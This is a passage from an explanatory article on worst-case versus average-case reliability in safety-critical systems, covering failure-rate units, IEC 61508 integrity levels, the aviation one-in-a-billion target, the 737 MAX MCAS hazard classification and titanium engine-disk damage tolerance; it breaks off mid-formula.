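# Worst-case and average-case reliability in safety-critical systems

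## What failure targets measure and why averages mislead

A failure target is the highest rate of a given dangerous failure that a design may have. Engineers design aircraft systems, jet engines, reactor protection systems and industrial safety controls to meet such targets, and before a product enters service, regulators expect its manufacturer to argue that it will meet them. Most purchases don't need such a target. For someone buying a thousand light bulbs, the mean lifetime is enough, because the buyer cares how long they last overall. Where a single rare failure can kill people, the mean is a poor guide because it can barely change while the number of deaths changes a thousandfold.

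*Average-case performance* is how well a system does with typical inputs or parts, usually summarised by a mean. *Worst-case performance* is how badly it can do with any input or part it may encounter. Few manufacturers can guarantee a strict worst case for a physical product, so engineers instead state a level of performance and the tiny probability that the system will do worse. That probability depends on the *tail* of the distribution, the rare extreme where the weakest parts and most damaging outputs lie.

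Gulfstream advertised a dispatch reliability of 99.7% for its G450 business jet, and Albright (2023), who flew one, recorded the same rate in his own log, with 598 trips out of 600 attempts. The figure is useful for planning schedules but has almost no bearing on safety. Dispatch reliability counts departures that no technical fault delayed or cancelled, so a flight that left on time and then crashed would count as a success.

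### A rate needs a unit

A *failure rate* is how often something fails per unit of *exposure*, which is the total number of hours, flights, demands or queries in which a failure could occur. A rate of "one in a million" is meaningless without the unit. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 9 × 10⁷ flight hours. A failure that occurs once per million flight hours will happen about 90 times in this fleet. If flights last three hours, one that occurs once per million flights will happen about 30 times. At once per million aircraft-years, the expected number is 0.03, so the failure will most likely never happen before the fleet retires.

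Aviation bodies report accidents per million flights, departures or flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours because it considers exposure time the measure that relates best to people's lives. Its reference is a life of 100 years, or roughly 876,000 hours. Someone who faced a hazard of one in a million per hour throughout that life would have a 58% chance of experiencing it. At the same hourly risk, a passenger who spends 1,000 hours of that life in the air has a chance of about one in a thousand.

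Failure rates per flight hour do not suit every hazard. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), analysts normally divide the probability of a failure during a flight of average length by that length in hours. If a fault matters only at touchdown and occurs in one landing in 100 million, its rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour on an aircraft that makes ten-hour flights and 10⁻⁸ per hour on one that makes one-hour flights, although each landing is equally dangerous.

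The definition of "failure" matters as much as the unit. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned parts, repeats an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does, it may burst at a higher pressure and more violently. A thinner tank with a relief valve can protect people better. Aviation regulators set their targets for *failure conditions*, which are harmful states of the whole aircraft, whatever combination of faults caused them. The strictest targets apply to *catastrophic* failure conditions, which cause multiple deaths and normally the loss of the aircraft.

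### Two suppliers of bolts

Suppose a bolt must carry a load of 60. Supplier A's bolts have a mean strength of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10. Supplier B's bolts are weaker on average, at 95, but more uniform, with a standard deviation of 5. If both sets of strengths are normally distributed, the load is four standard deviations below A's mean and seven below B's. About 3 in 100,000 of A's bolts will fail under it, compared with about 1 in 10¹² of B's, so A's bolts are more than ten million times as likely to fail despite their higher mean strength.

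If 1 in 100,000 of B's bolts has a hidden crack that leaves it with a strength near 50, the mean falls from 95 to 94.99955 and the standard deviation rises from 5 to about 5.002. Ordinary sampling would not detect either change. But the failure rate rises to about 1 in 100,000 bolts, roughly eight million times what it was, and practically every bolt that fails is a cracked one. A buyer who pulls 1,000 sample bolts until they break has a 99% chance of finding no cracked bolts and recording excellent strength statistics.

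Even with the cracks, B's bolts fail about a third as often as A's. The harm comes from relying on the figure of 1 in 10¹², which nobody measured. It was calculated by extending a curve that fits ordinary bolts into a region where cracked bolts cause almost all the failures. A designer who trusted it might fit one bolt where two would be prudent. The cracks also change which improvements are worth paying for. If B bought better steel and raised the mean of its sound bolts to 100, the cracked ones would break as before. An inspection that caught nine cracks in ten would cut the failure rate tenfold, though it would raise the mean by only 0.0004.

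Mean lifetimes have the same weakness. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the standard definitions. The reliability function R(t) is the probability that a component works until time t, and the mean time to failure is the average lifetime. Two pumps could both have a mean lifetime of 10,000 hours even if one always wears out between 9,000 and 11,000 hours and the other fails at a constant rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour, so that R(t) = e^(−t/10,000). Over the first 100 hours, the first pump would never fail, while the second would have about a 1% chance of failing. Many real components fail often when new, seldom in middle life and often again as they wear. Engineers call this pattern the bathtub curve, and a single mean can't show it.

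### Many parts and many hours

Whether a failure rate of one bolt in 100,000 is tolerable depends on how many bolts the machine contains. If a system needs all of its parts and they fail independently, its chance of working is the product of the parts' chances of working. Albright gives the example of a bicycle whose wheels work 70% of the time, pedals 99% and handlebars 90%, so the bicycle works 0.7 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 62%, of the time. With n parts that each fail with probability p, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 parts, that is about 1% if p is 10⁻⁶. If p is 10⁻³, each part is 99.9% reliable, but all 10,000 work only about once in 22,000 tries.

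The parts can have different failure probabilities. If 9,999 of them each fail with probability 10⁻⁹ and the last with probability 10⁻², the system again fails about 1% of the time, nearly always because of that one part. Perfecting the other 9,999 would barely reduce the system's failure rate.

For small rates, addition gives almost the same answer as the formula. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* tells designers to add the hourly failure rates along a chain of components and compare the sum with the limit for the whole safety function. If the chain needs every component to work, the sum never understates the risk, even if the failures are related. But multiplying two small probabilities to account for a backup assumes that the two failures are independent. A common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several parts together, makes that calculation invalid.

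To set a target, engineers divide the number of accidents that people will tolerate by the exposure, then by the number of separate ways the system can fail catastrophically. In the fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a single failure condition at 10⁻⁶ per hour would cause an expected 90 accidents over 30 years. At 10⁻⁹ it would cause 0.09, or about a 9% chance of at least one. But an aircraft has many failure conditions, and 100 of them at 10⁻⁹ each would bring the expected total to nine. To hold that total to one, designers would have to keep each condition near 10⁻¹⁰.

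In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) does the same division for a fleet of only 100 aircraft, which fly about 10⁷ hours in total, and gets the 10⁻⁹ per hour that aviation uses for catastrophic failure conditions. He adds that recent types have production runs in the thousands, fly more hours and stay in service longer than the calculation assumes. At the same failure rate, ten times the flight hours means ten times the accidents. The other inputs are no more certain, because the number of accidents to tolerate is a value judgement and a count of failure conditions can include only those somebody thought of.

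### An average over catastrophes

A failure target is itself an average. The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the predicted number of occurrences over the operating life of all airplanes of a type, divided by their total flight hours. A safety engineer and a buyer of light bulbs average different quantities. In a mean strength, a bolt of strength 140 makes up for one of strength 50. In a failure rate, each bolt counts as 1 if it breaks under the load and 0 if it holds. Bolts of strength 140 and 61 both count as 0, so the extra strength of one bolt can't offset the failure of another.

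Such an average can still hide flights with a much higher risk. Suppose that on one flight in a thousand a backup has a *latent failure*, a fault that stays unnoticed until something else fails or an inspection finds it. On those flights the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ per hour, on all others it is practically zero, and the average is 10⁻⁹. Albright objects to averages as a pilot. Gulfstream pilots hear that their flight controls will degrade to a backup mode less than once per 10 million flight hours, and he replies that the figure does not matter if that one hour happens while he is flying. The average is still the right measure for the fleet as a whole, because it predicts the number of accidents. But it describes individual flights badly, so the FAA adds requirements that a low average cannot satisfy, including that no single failure may be catastrophic.

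A guarantee for every input is a stronger claim than any rate. *Safety* states such a guarantee for a machine-learned classifier f: for all inputs x and x′, if the distance d(x, x′) is less than ε, then f(x) = f(x′). This means that inputs close together must receive the same answer. One counterexample refutes the claim, however rare that input is, and any model that sorts inputs into classes has some inputs so near a boundary that a tiny change puts them in a different class. Researchers can instead measure a model's average robustness over many inputs, but *Safety* points out that it is not obvious how to interpret that number in a safety argument.

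The difference between average-case and worst-case reliability matters most when an attacker chooses the inputs, because a failure rate holds only for a particular mix of inputs. A traffic-sign reader might misread one sign in a billion on ordinary roads, which meets a demanding failure target, yet fail every time on a stop sign with a few small stickers in the right places.

Engineers would take the guarantee if they could have it. But Rushby argues in *Explaining Certification* that because the environment is uncertain, nobody can eliminate hazards with certainty, so claims about the whole system have to be quantitative. A proof that software matches its specification does not show that the specification fits the world. Supplier B could come close to a guarantee by loading every bolt to 60 before shipping it, but that would cover each bolt only on the day of the test, because corrosion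 could weaken it afterwards.

### What a clean record supports

When a part has never failed in testing, its observed failure rate is zero, which is clearly too optimistic. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, recommends a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients had an adverse event, we can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/n. If the true failure rate per trial is p, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher failure rate, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

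By this *rule of three*, supplier B's customer needs 300,000 tests without a failure to support a claim of 1 in 100,000. If the fleet of 1,000 aircraft flew all its 9 × 10⁷ hours without a given failure, that record would support a claimed rate no lower than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Albright recalls that NASA experts once put the chance of a space shuttle accident at 1 in 100,000, while line engineers on the booster rockets thought it was 1 in 100. The shuttle had flown 24 missions without a loss before Challenger in 1986, enough to support only a claim that the accident rate was below about 12%. Over the whole program, two shuttles were lost in 135 launches, or about 1 in 68.

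The rule applies only if the trials are independent and resemble later use. If all of B's cracks come from one bad furnace batch and the samples come from a different batch, 300,000 successes are no evidence about the bad one.

Statisticians also dispute whether such a cautious bound leads to good decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that it can backfire when it is used in further calculations. They recommend a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior probability based on what is already known and updates it with the test results. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises the problem of mixing methods in a comparison. Suppose that, in 1,000 trials each, an old valve failed twice and a new one never failed. The observed frequency for the old valve is 0.2%, but the rule of three gives 0.3% for the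 new one, so the valve that never failed looks worse.

The same paper warns that combining several bounds compounds their pessimism. If each of 100 components passes 3,000 tests, the rule bounds each component's failure rate at 0.1%, and adding the bounds gives 10% for a system that needs them all. But if the components fail independently, the tests together are as informative as 3,000 failure-free trials of the whole system, which would bound its failure rate at 0.1%.

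These are good reasons to apply the rule once, to the system or failure of interest, and not to use its results in longer calculations. But the Bayesian alternative depends almost entirely on the prior when failures are very rare. If the target is 10⁻⁹ and the record covers a few thousand hours, the tests barely change the estimate.

### The safety integrity levels of IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, grades safety functions in four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level has two numerical targets (Pepperl+Fuchs). For a function that has to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown valve, the target is the average probability that it fails when needed. For a function that acts more often or all the time, such as the light curtain that stops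 a press when a hand comes near, the target is the number of dangerous failures per hour. Ladkin (2005) gives the upper limit for the most critical systems as one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

| Level | At most one demand a year: average probability of dangerous failure per demand | More than one demand a year, or continuous use: average frequency of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
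| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000. They roughly agree at one demand a year, because a year has 8,760 hours. At that rate, a function that fails on one demand in 1,000 fails about once in 9 million hours.

Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* derives the per-demand target by dividing the tolerable hazard rate by the demand rate. If a plant's operators will accept one explosion every 10,000 years, and pressure rises dangerously once every five years, the relief system may fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000, which falls within SIL 3.

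Both columns hold averages. The IEC now calls the hourly measure the *average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour*, replacing the older wording "average probability". The per-demand figure is also an average over time. Suppose a shutdown valve jams unnoticed at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and its operators test it once a year. It almost certainly works just after a test, but the chance that it has jammed rises to about 0.9% just before the next one. The average over the year is about 0.44%, within SIL 2. Testing the same valve every month would lower the average to about 0.04%, within SIL 3.

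The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third. Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists a clarification on artificial intelligence among the changes to the new edition's scope.

Even suppliers to the industry confuse the two units. Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ Frequently Asked Questions* prints the per-demand figures under the heading "Probability of dangerous failure per hour". A designer who relied on that heading could accept as SIL 4 a device that fails dangerously about once in 10,000 hours, or a little over a year of continuous use. The hourly limit for SIL 4 is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years.

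## The one-in-a-billion target for aircraft systems

Aviation regulators allow a catastrophic failure condition about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The figure grew out of British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The FAA still uses it in Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, the August 2024 edition of its system safety guidance. Manufacturers of large airliners can follow this guidance to show that they comply with section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness regulations.

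### From Concorde to the FAA

Before the 1950s most aircraft systems were simple and self-contained, and regulators wrote rules about particular parts. One early code required guards on chain sprockets so that the chain could not jam. Regulators later began to specify how safe a system had to be and left the designer to show by analysis and tests that it met the requirement. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, traces this change to the automatic landing systems of the early 1960s, which had so many connections and dependencies that they were not obviously safe.

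British regulators then extended this approach to Concorde. According to the history in the FAA circular, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. This ceiling covered all catastrophic failure conditions together, with no separate limit for each.

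The total proved impractical to check because analysts would have had to assess every hazard and add up the results. In later requirements for other aircraft, the British regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total of 10⁻⁷ per hour equally among them, which allowed each 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA adopted this approach in its first circular on the subject, in September 1982.

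Vincent instead puts the accident rate in the 1970s at about four per million hours. In his account, systems also caused a tenth of accidents, or four per 10 million hours, and regulators chose a target of one per 10 million because they wanted new aircraft to be safer. The target therefore required a fourfold improvement if Vincent's history is right, but only held new aircraft to the existing rate if the FAA's is.

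In both accounts the 100 is an assumption. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total risk would be three times the overall ceiling even though every condition met its own limit. The real number may also be lower than 100, since Vincent says that only a few conditions can be catastrophic at the level of the whole aircraft, such as an unrecoverable loss of control.

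Rushby's calculation from fleet hours, quoted in Pike's post on the origin of the number, also assumes 100 failure conditions, ten in each of ten subsystems. It is meant to ensure that none occurs in the life of the fleet. But if each has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of accidents over 10⁷ fleet hours is 100 × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁷ = 1, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. Pike confirms that (1 − 10⁻⁹)¹⁰⁰ is greater than 1 − 10⁻⁷, but this shows only that the chance of any of the failures occurring in a single hour is below 10⁻⁷.

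The FAA gives a better reason for keeping the figure, which is that service experience has shown the resulting level of safety to be acceptable. But that experience supports the whole method, including the design rules that accompany the number, so it can't show that 10⁻⁹ would be enough without them.

### The severity ladder

Before calculating failure rates, manufacturers carry out a *functional hazard assessment*. They consider what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped or worked incorrectly, and put each failure condition into one of five classes. The class determines how often that condition is permitted to occur.

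| Class | Typical effect | Highest permitted average rate per flight hour | Regulators' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | Probable |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | Remote |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | Extremely remote |
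| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | Extremely improbable |

The FAA treats these limits as approximate because component failure data are imprecise. It asks for rates "on the order of" the stated figures and may accept twice the limit for a major condition and three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one. A catastrophic condition with a calculated rate of 3 × 10⁻⁹ could therefore pass.

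Regulators disagreed about where the top class should begin. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA's final rule revising section 25.1309, reports that Canada's regulator wanted any death to count as catastrophic. The FAA refused because the change would have departed from long-standing practice and the European definition. It also withdrew a proposed note defining a "small number" of deaths in the hazardous class as one. Manufacturers had called the note too restrictive, and applicants can still interpret the phrase according to the size of the aircraft and fleet.

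The class also determines how closely anyone examines the design. For a major condition, the FAA will usually accept a comparison with similar equipment that has a good service record. For each hazardous or catastrophic condition, it normally expects a detailed analysis, usually with calculated probabilities. One standard method, *failure modes and effects analysis*, starts from a component failure and works up to its effect on the aircraft. The other, *fault tree analysis*, starts from the harmful outcome and works down to the combinations of failures that could produce it. If engineers put a condition in too low a class, they accept a higher failure rate and skip the analysis most likely to reveal their mistake.

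### No single failure

Section 25.1309 requires every catastrophic failure condition to be extremely improbable, and it also requires that no such condition result from a single failure. A manufacturer can't satisfy the single-failure requirement by calculating a very low failure rate. Designers have to assume that any one element will fail during any one flight, regardless of its probability, and show that the aircraft survives.

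During the rulemaking, Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator asked the FAA to change a related new section on how system failures affect the aircraft's structure. They wanted it to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable. Boeing supported including them whatever their probability. The FAA included them, arguing that excluding them would reduce safety and that it had long refused to accept any single failure as extremely improbable.

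One good reason for this refusal is the amount of testing needed to show that a single part is reliable enough. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion hours of failure-free testing to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for one part. If catastrophe instead requires two independent parts to fail in the same one-hour flight, each part needs a rate of only about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, because the square of that is about 10⁻⁹. About 100,000 hours of failure-free testing would support that rate for each part.

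Whether a system meets the target depends on whether its failures are independent. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent of each other. If one leaking pipe can disable two computers, the loss of both counts as one failure. Other shared causes on the FAA's list include a lost power supply, a local fire, a maintenance error and a faulty sensor that feeds several systems.

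There is a narrow exception for failures so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that they would not happen. The FAA forbids applicants to use probabilities to make that case. Some parts also fall under other regulations. For example, separate rules cover bursting engine rotors because an engine disk has no backup.

### Latent failures

Two independent failures can still be a weak defence if one of them may already be present when the aircraft takes off. Before 2024, as the FAA acknowledges, its regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure and one further failure could together cause a catastrophe. The new rule tells manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical and otherwise to keep them as short as possible. Where two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more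 than one flight, the manufacturer must also show three things:

- adding further fault tolerance is impractical;
- once any one latent failure has occurred, the remaining risk of catastrophe is remote, meaning on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less;
- the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with any one active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

A design must meet these limits as well as the 10⁻⁹ target, so it can't reach both limits at once. If the remaining risk is 10⁻⁵ per hour, the latent failure can be present on at most 1 flight in 10,000.

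In Appendix D of the circular, the FAA works through an example for an aircraft whose flights last 2.5 hours. One path to catastrophe combines an active failure, which takes effect at once, with a latent one. The active failure has a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so its probability during a flight is 10⁻⁷ × 2.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The latent failure has a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and can persist for 1,000 hours, so its probability by the end of that period is 4 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 = 4 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 10⁻⁹ per flight, and dividing by 2.5 hours gives 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is less than half the target.

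The design still does not comply, because 4 × 10⁻³ is four times the limit for a latent failure. By the end of the 1,000 hours, about 1 aircraft in 250 would be flying in a state where one more failure would cause a catastrophe. If mechanics checked the part every 250 hours, the probability of a latent failure would fall to 10⁻³ and this path would comply.

The same example contains a latent failure that is very unlikely to be present but leaves too much risk if it is. It occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and lasts at most 10 hours, so its probability is 10⁻⁵. (One row of the table gives the rate as 1 × 10⁶, but only 10⁻⁶ matches the probability beside it.) Once this failure is present, either of two active failures would be catastrophic. Their rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵ per hour add up to 3 × 10⁻⁵, three times the limit for the remaining risk.

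The example's seven combinations of failures have a total probability of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. The whole failure condition would therefore meet the 10⁻⁹ target, and a manufacturer who calculated only that average would have no reason to change the design.

The rate at which a latent fault arises can mislead in the same way. An anonymous critique on MathPages, *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, gives the hypothetical example of a fault that arises seven times in the life of a fleet and leaves the aircraft one more failure away from catastrophe. If mechanics find the fault after 10 flights each time, the fleet makes 70 flights in that state, but if they find it after 10,000, the fleet makes 70,000, even though the fault arises no more often.

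The critic's main complaint is that the FAA misstated the formula for the average when it revised the circular. Analysts should add up the probability that the fault is present on each flight and divide the sum by the number of flights. For latent failures, the printed formula instead divides the probability on one unspecified flight by the number of flights. In the FAA's first example, 1,000 hours contain 400 flights, and the latent fault is present on an average of about 2 flights in 1,000. The probability on the last flight is 4 × 10⁻³, so using that flight in the printed formula gives 4 × 10⁻³ ÷ 400, or 1 in 100,000, which is 200 times too low. The text just before the formula describes the correct method, so a careful analyst would probably notice the conflict.

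### What the calculation leaves out

The FAA applies these numbers only to what it calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, and does not treat them as goals for the accident rate. Worn bearings and failed circuits qualify because engineers can estimate their failure rates from records. The category excludes design mistakes because every aircraft of the type has them from its first flight. For complex systems, the FAA relies instead on *development assurance*, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. Flight software depends almost entirely on this process.

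Even for hardware, a calculated rate of 10⁻⁹ is not enough to call a failure condition extremely improbable if experience shows that the condition can occur. The FAA wants applicants to justify their data and assumptions and to add a margin where they can't confirm them.

Safety analyses assign no probability to human error, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how often pilots or mechanics will make mistakes. If the crew can recognise a failure and the response does not overload them, the analyst may assume that they will respond correctly. This assumption can move a failure condition down a class and raise its permitted rate a hundredfold.

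A related weakness, according to Vincent, is that no systematic process checks whether the assumptions in a safety assessment stay valid while the certified aircraft is in service. Engineers may therefore revisit them only after an accident or incident. He recommends that manufacturers keep updating their assessments with data from flights.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX 8, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, killing 157. On both flights, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had activated when it should not have. MCAS is a flight-control function that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

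Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which would have made it unstable in some rare flight conditions (Albright, 2019, *Case Study Lion Air 610*). MCAS was meant to compensate. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and it reacted to a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.

Boeing classified unintended MCAS movement of the stabilizer as major in the normal flight envelope, the range of conditions in which the aircraft usually flies. According to Bellamy's (2019) report on the Lion Air crash investigation, Boeing reasoned that pilots could counter the movement with the stabilizer trim controls and the cutout switches, which disconnect the trim motor. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT), which investigated the crash, noted that Boeing did not have to carry out a failure modes and effects analysis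 or a fault tree analysis for a major rating, because only hazardous and catastrophic conditions required them (findings reproduced by AirInsight).

Boeing's classification of the condition as major also explains how MCAS could be allowed to activate on one faulty angle-of-attack reading. The rule against single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, and a major condition may result from one failure if that failure is rare enough. If Boeing had called the condition catastrophic, the rule would have prohibited the design however reliable the sensor was. A hazardous rating would not have prohibited it outright, but it would have required the detailed analysis, and a fault tree would have shown that one faulty sensor could lead to a nose-down command.

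A major condition may occur up to 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could therefore have 30 a year and stay within the limit. That is tolerable only if crews recover practically every time. If they failed once in 30 events, the fleet would lose an aircraft every year.

On Lion Air's aircraft, the faulty reading came from a replacement sensor. Investigators found that it had not been calibrated properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). A failure rate for sensors that wear out or break would not have predicted this error. A second sensor could have revealed it if MCAS had compared the two readings and not acted when they disagreed.

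Boeing also assumed, following FAA guidance, that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but AirlineRatings reports that the Lion Air crew took longer. The KNKT concluded that the assumptions about crew response, together with the repeated MCAS activations, were incorrect and inconsistent with a "major" rating.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reached a similar view of both accidents. It found that the pilots had not responded as the hazard assessments assumed, and that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents* reproduces the board's conclusion that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts and indications could affect pilots' responses.

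During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on its command to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement. That limit applied to each activation separately, so repeated activations could move the stabilizer further, which made the hazard worse. *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), from the specialist blog Satcom Guru, argues that repeated activations gave a malfunctioning MCAS unlimited authority over the stabilizer, and that this should have made the condition hazardous.

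Design was only part of the cause. AIN's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures Boeing FAA and Crew* (2019) reports that the nine main contributing factors the KNKT listed also involved weak regulatory oversight, poor cockpit coordination and maintenance lapses. Albright worries that blaming the aircraft will distract from the need for better pilot training. His concern has some support, since Bellamy notes that the crew of the flight before the Lion Air accident used the cutout procedure.

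But this does not justify the major rating. A major failure significantly increases the crew's workload, whereas a hazardous one can overload the crew so badly that they can't be relied on to do their tasks accurately or completely. The outcome was catastrophic when crews failed to recover, and if recovery depended on which crew was flying, the hazardous rating fits better.

FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), on the aircraft's return to service, lists the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first safety issue. Boeing redesigned MCAS, and an advisory board reviewed the change. According to FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing supplied the final fault trees for MCAS in an integrated safety assessment dated August 2020, which the board accepted.

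The 2024 circular also sets a higher standard for assumptions about pilots. Manufacturers should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, allow for the number of failures that a crew faces, and consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. In complex situations, manufacturers may need to confirm their conclusions in a simulator. The FAA still does not ask for a probability that the crew will fail, so the class of a failure condition that depends on the crew's response remains a judgement that calculations of hardware failure rates cannot check.

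## Hidden flaws in jet engine disks

The blades of a jet engine fit into heavy metal disks that spin thousands of times a minute. If a disk bursts, its pieces can break through the engine casing, and no second disk can take over. Manufacturers therefore have to make each disk reliable enough on its own. For decades they did this mainly by retiring disks before metal without flaws would crack. After a crash in 1989, they also began to calculate how often a hidden flaw would break a disk before it was due to be retired.

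### United Airlines Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 was cruising from Denver towards Chicago when the front fan disk of its tail engine broke apart. According to the NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), the break-up disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's flight controls. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two wing engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but the aircraft broke up on landing. The board counted 111 deaths among the 296 people on board, excluding a passenger who died of his injuries 31 days later.

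The 300-pound titanium disk had contained a flaw since the metal was made 19 years earlier (Los Angeles Times' *Iowa Air Crash Laid to Metallurgical Flaw* (1989)). This kind of flaw, called *hard alpha*, is a small region of titanium made very hard and often brittle by excess nitrogen, oxygen or carbon, and it often contains voids or cracks. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1990) places the flaw on the inner surface of the disk's bore, the hole at its centre. A fatigue crack grew from the flaw until the disk failed.

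The NTSB recorded that United had inspected the disk six times, most recently 760 flights before the accident. The board began its statement of probable cause with the finding that United's engine overhaul facility had missed the crack because its inspection and quality control procedures did not allow enough for human limitations.

The aircraft had three hydraulic systems to protect it if one or two failed. But the burst was a common-cause failure, and its debris spread too widely and with too much energy for the protection the designers had provided.

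### Why a retirement age was not enough

The older approach is the *safe-life* method, which the FAA's *Damage Tolerance for High Energy Turbine Engine Rotors* (2017) describes in detail. Engineers define a demanding but typical flight, from engine start to shutdown, and calculate the temperature and stress throughout the disk. They also put test specimens under repeated load until cracks form. They use the results to estimate a minimum life, the number of flights by which only about 1 disk in 1,000 would have started to crack. The certified retirement age is a fraction of that minimum. Airlines must scrap the disk at that age, even if it looks perfect.

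Safe-life engineers therefore already used the tail of a distribution rather than its mean. But that distribution covered only sound metal, because the method assumes that manufacturers can eliminate abnormal material.

As with the cracked bolts, a longer average life would not have helped. Suppose sound disks start to crack after 60,000 flights on average, and airlines retire them at 20,000. A disk with hard alpha might burst at 15,000, because its crack starts to grow on the first flight. If a new alloy doubled the average to 120,000 by delaying the formation of cracks, the flawed disk would still burst at 15,000. The new alloy could even cause more accidents if the manufacturer used it to raise the retirement age to 40,000, because flaws too small to break a disk in 20,000 flights would have time to do so.

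After the accident, engine manufacturers worked with the FAA on a method based on *damage tolerance*, which means designing and inspecting a part on the assumption that it already contains a flaw. The FAA published the method in January 2001 as Advisory Circular 33.14-1 and made damage tolerance a requirement in 2007. The method supplements the retirement age, and a manufacturer can't use it to keep a disk in service longer.

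### How the calculation works

The current version for titanium is Advisory Circular 33.70-3, the FAA's *Damage Tolerance for Material Anomalies in Titanium Life-Limited Turbine Engine Rotors* (2023). It includes a test case that manufacturers use to check their software. The test disk is a plain titanium ring that weighs about 127 kg and has a service life of 20,000 flights.

The first input is the number of flaws. Hard alpha is so rare that the FAA counts it per million pounds of titanium, using a curve that shows how many flaws exceed each size. The curve describes finished parts, so it already accounts for the chance that ultrasonic inspectors missed a flaw in both the billet and the forging. A manufacturer multiplies the number from the curve by the disk's weight to get the chance that the disk contains a flaw above a given size.

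The second input is stress. A flaw in a highly stressed place will break the disk sooner, so an engineer divides the disk into zones. The test disk has 36 zones, and its stress rises from about 400 megapascals (MPa) at the rim to about 572 MPa at the bore. Thin zones cover the surface, where cracks grow differently from cracks deep in the metal.

The third step is to calculate how fast a crack would grow in each zone. For the test disk, the FAA gives the growth per flight in metres as

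da/dN = 9.25 × 10⁻¹³ × (ΔK)^3.87

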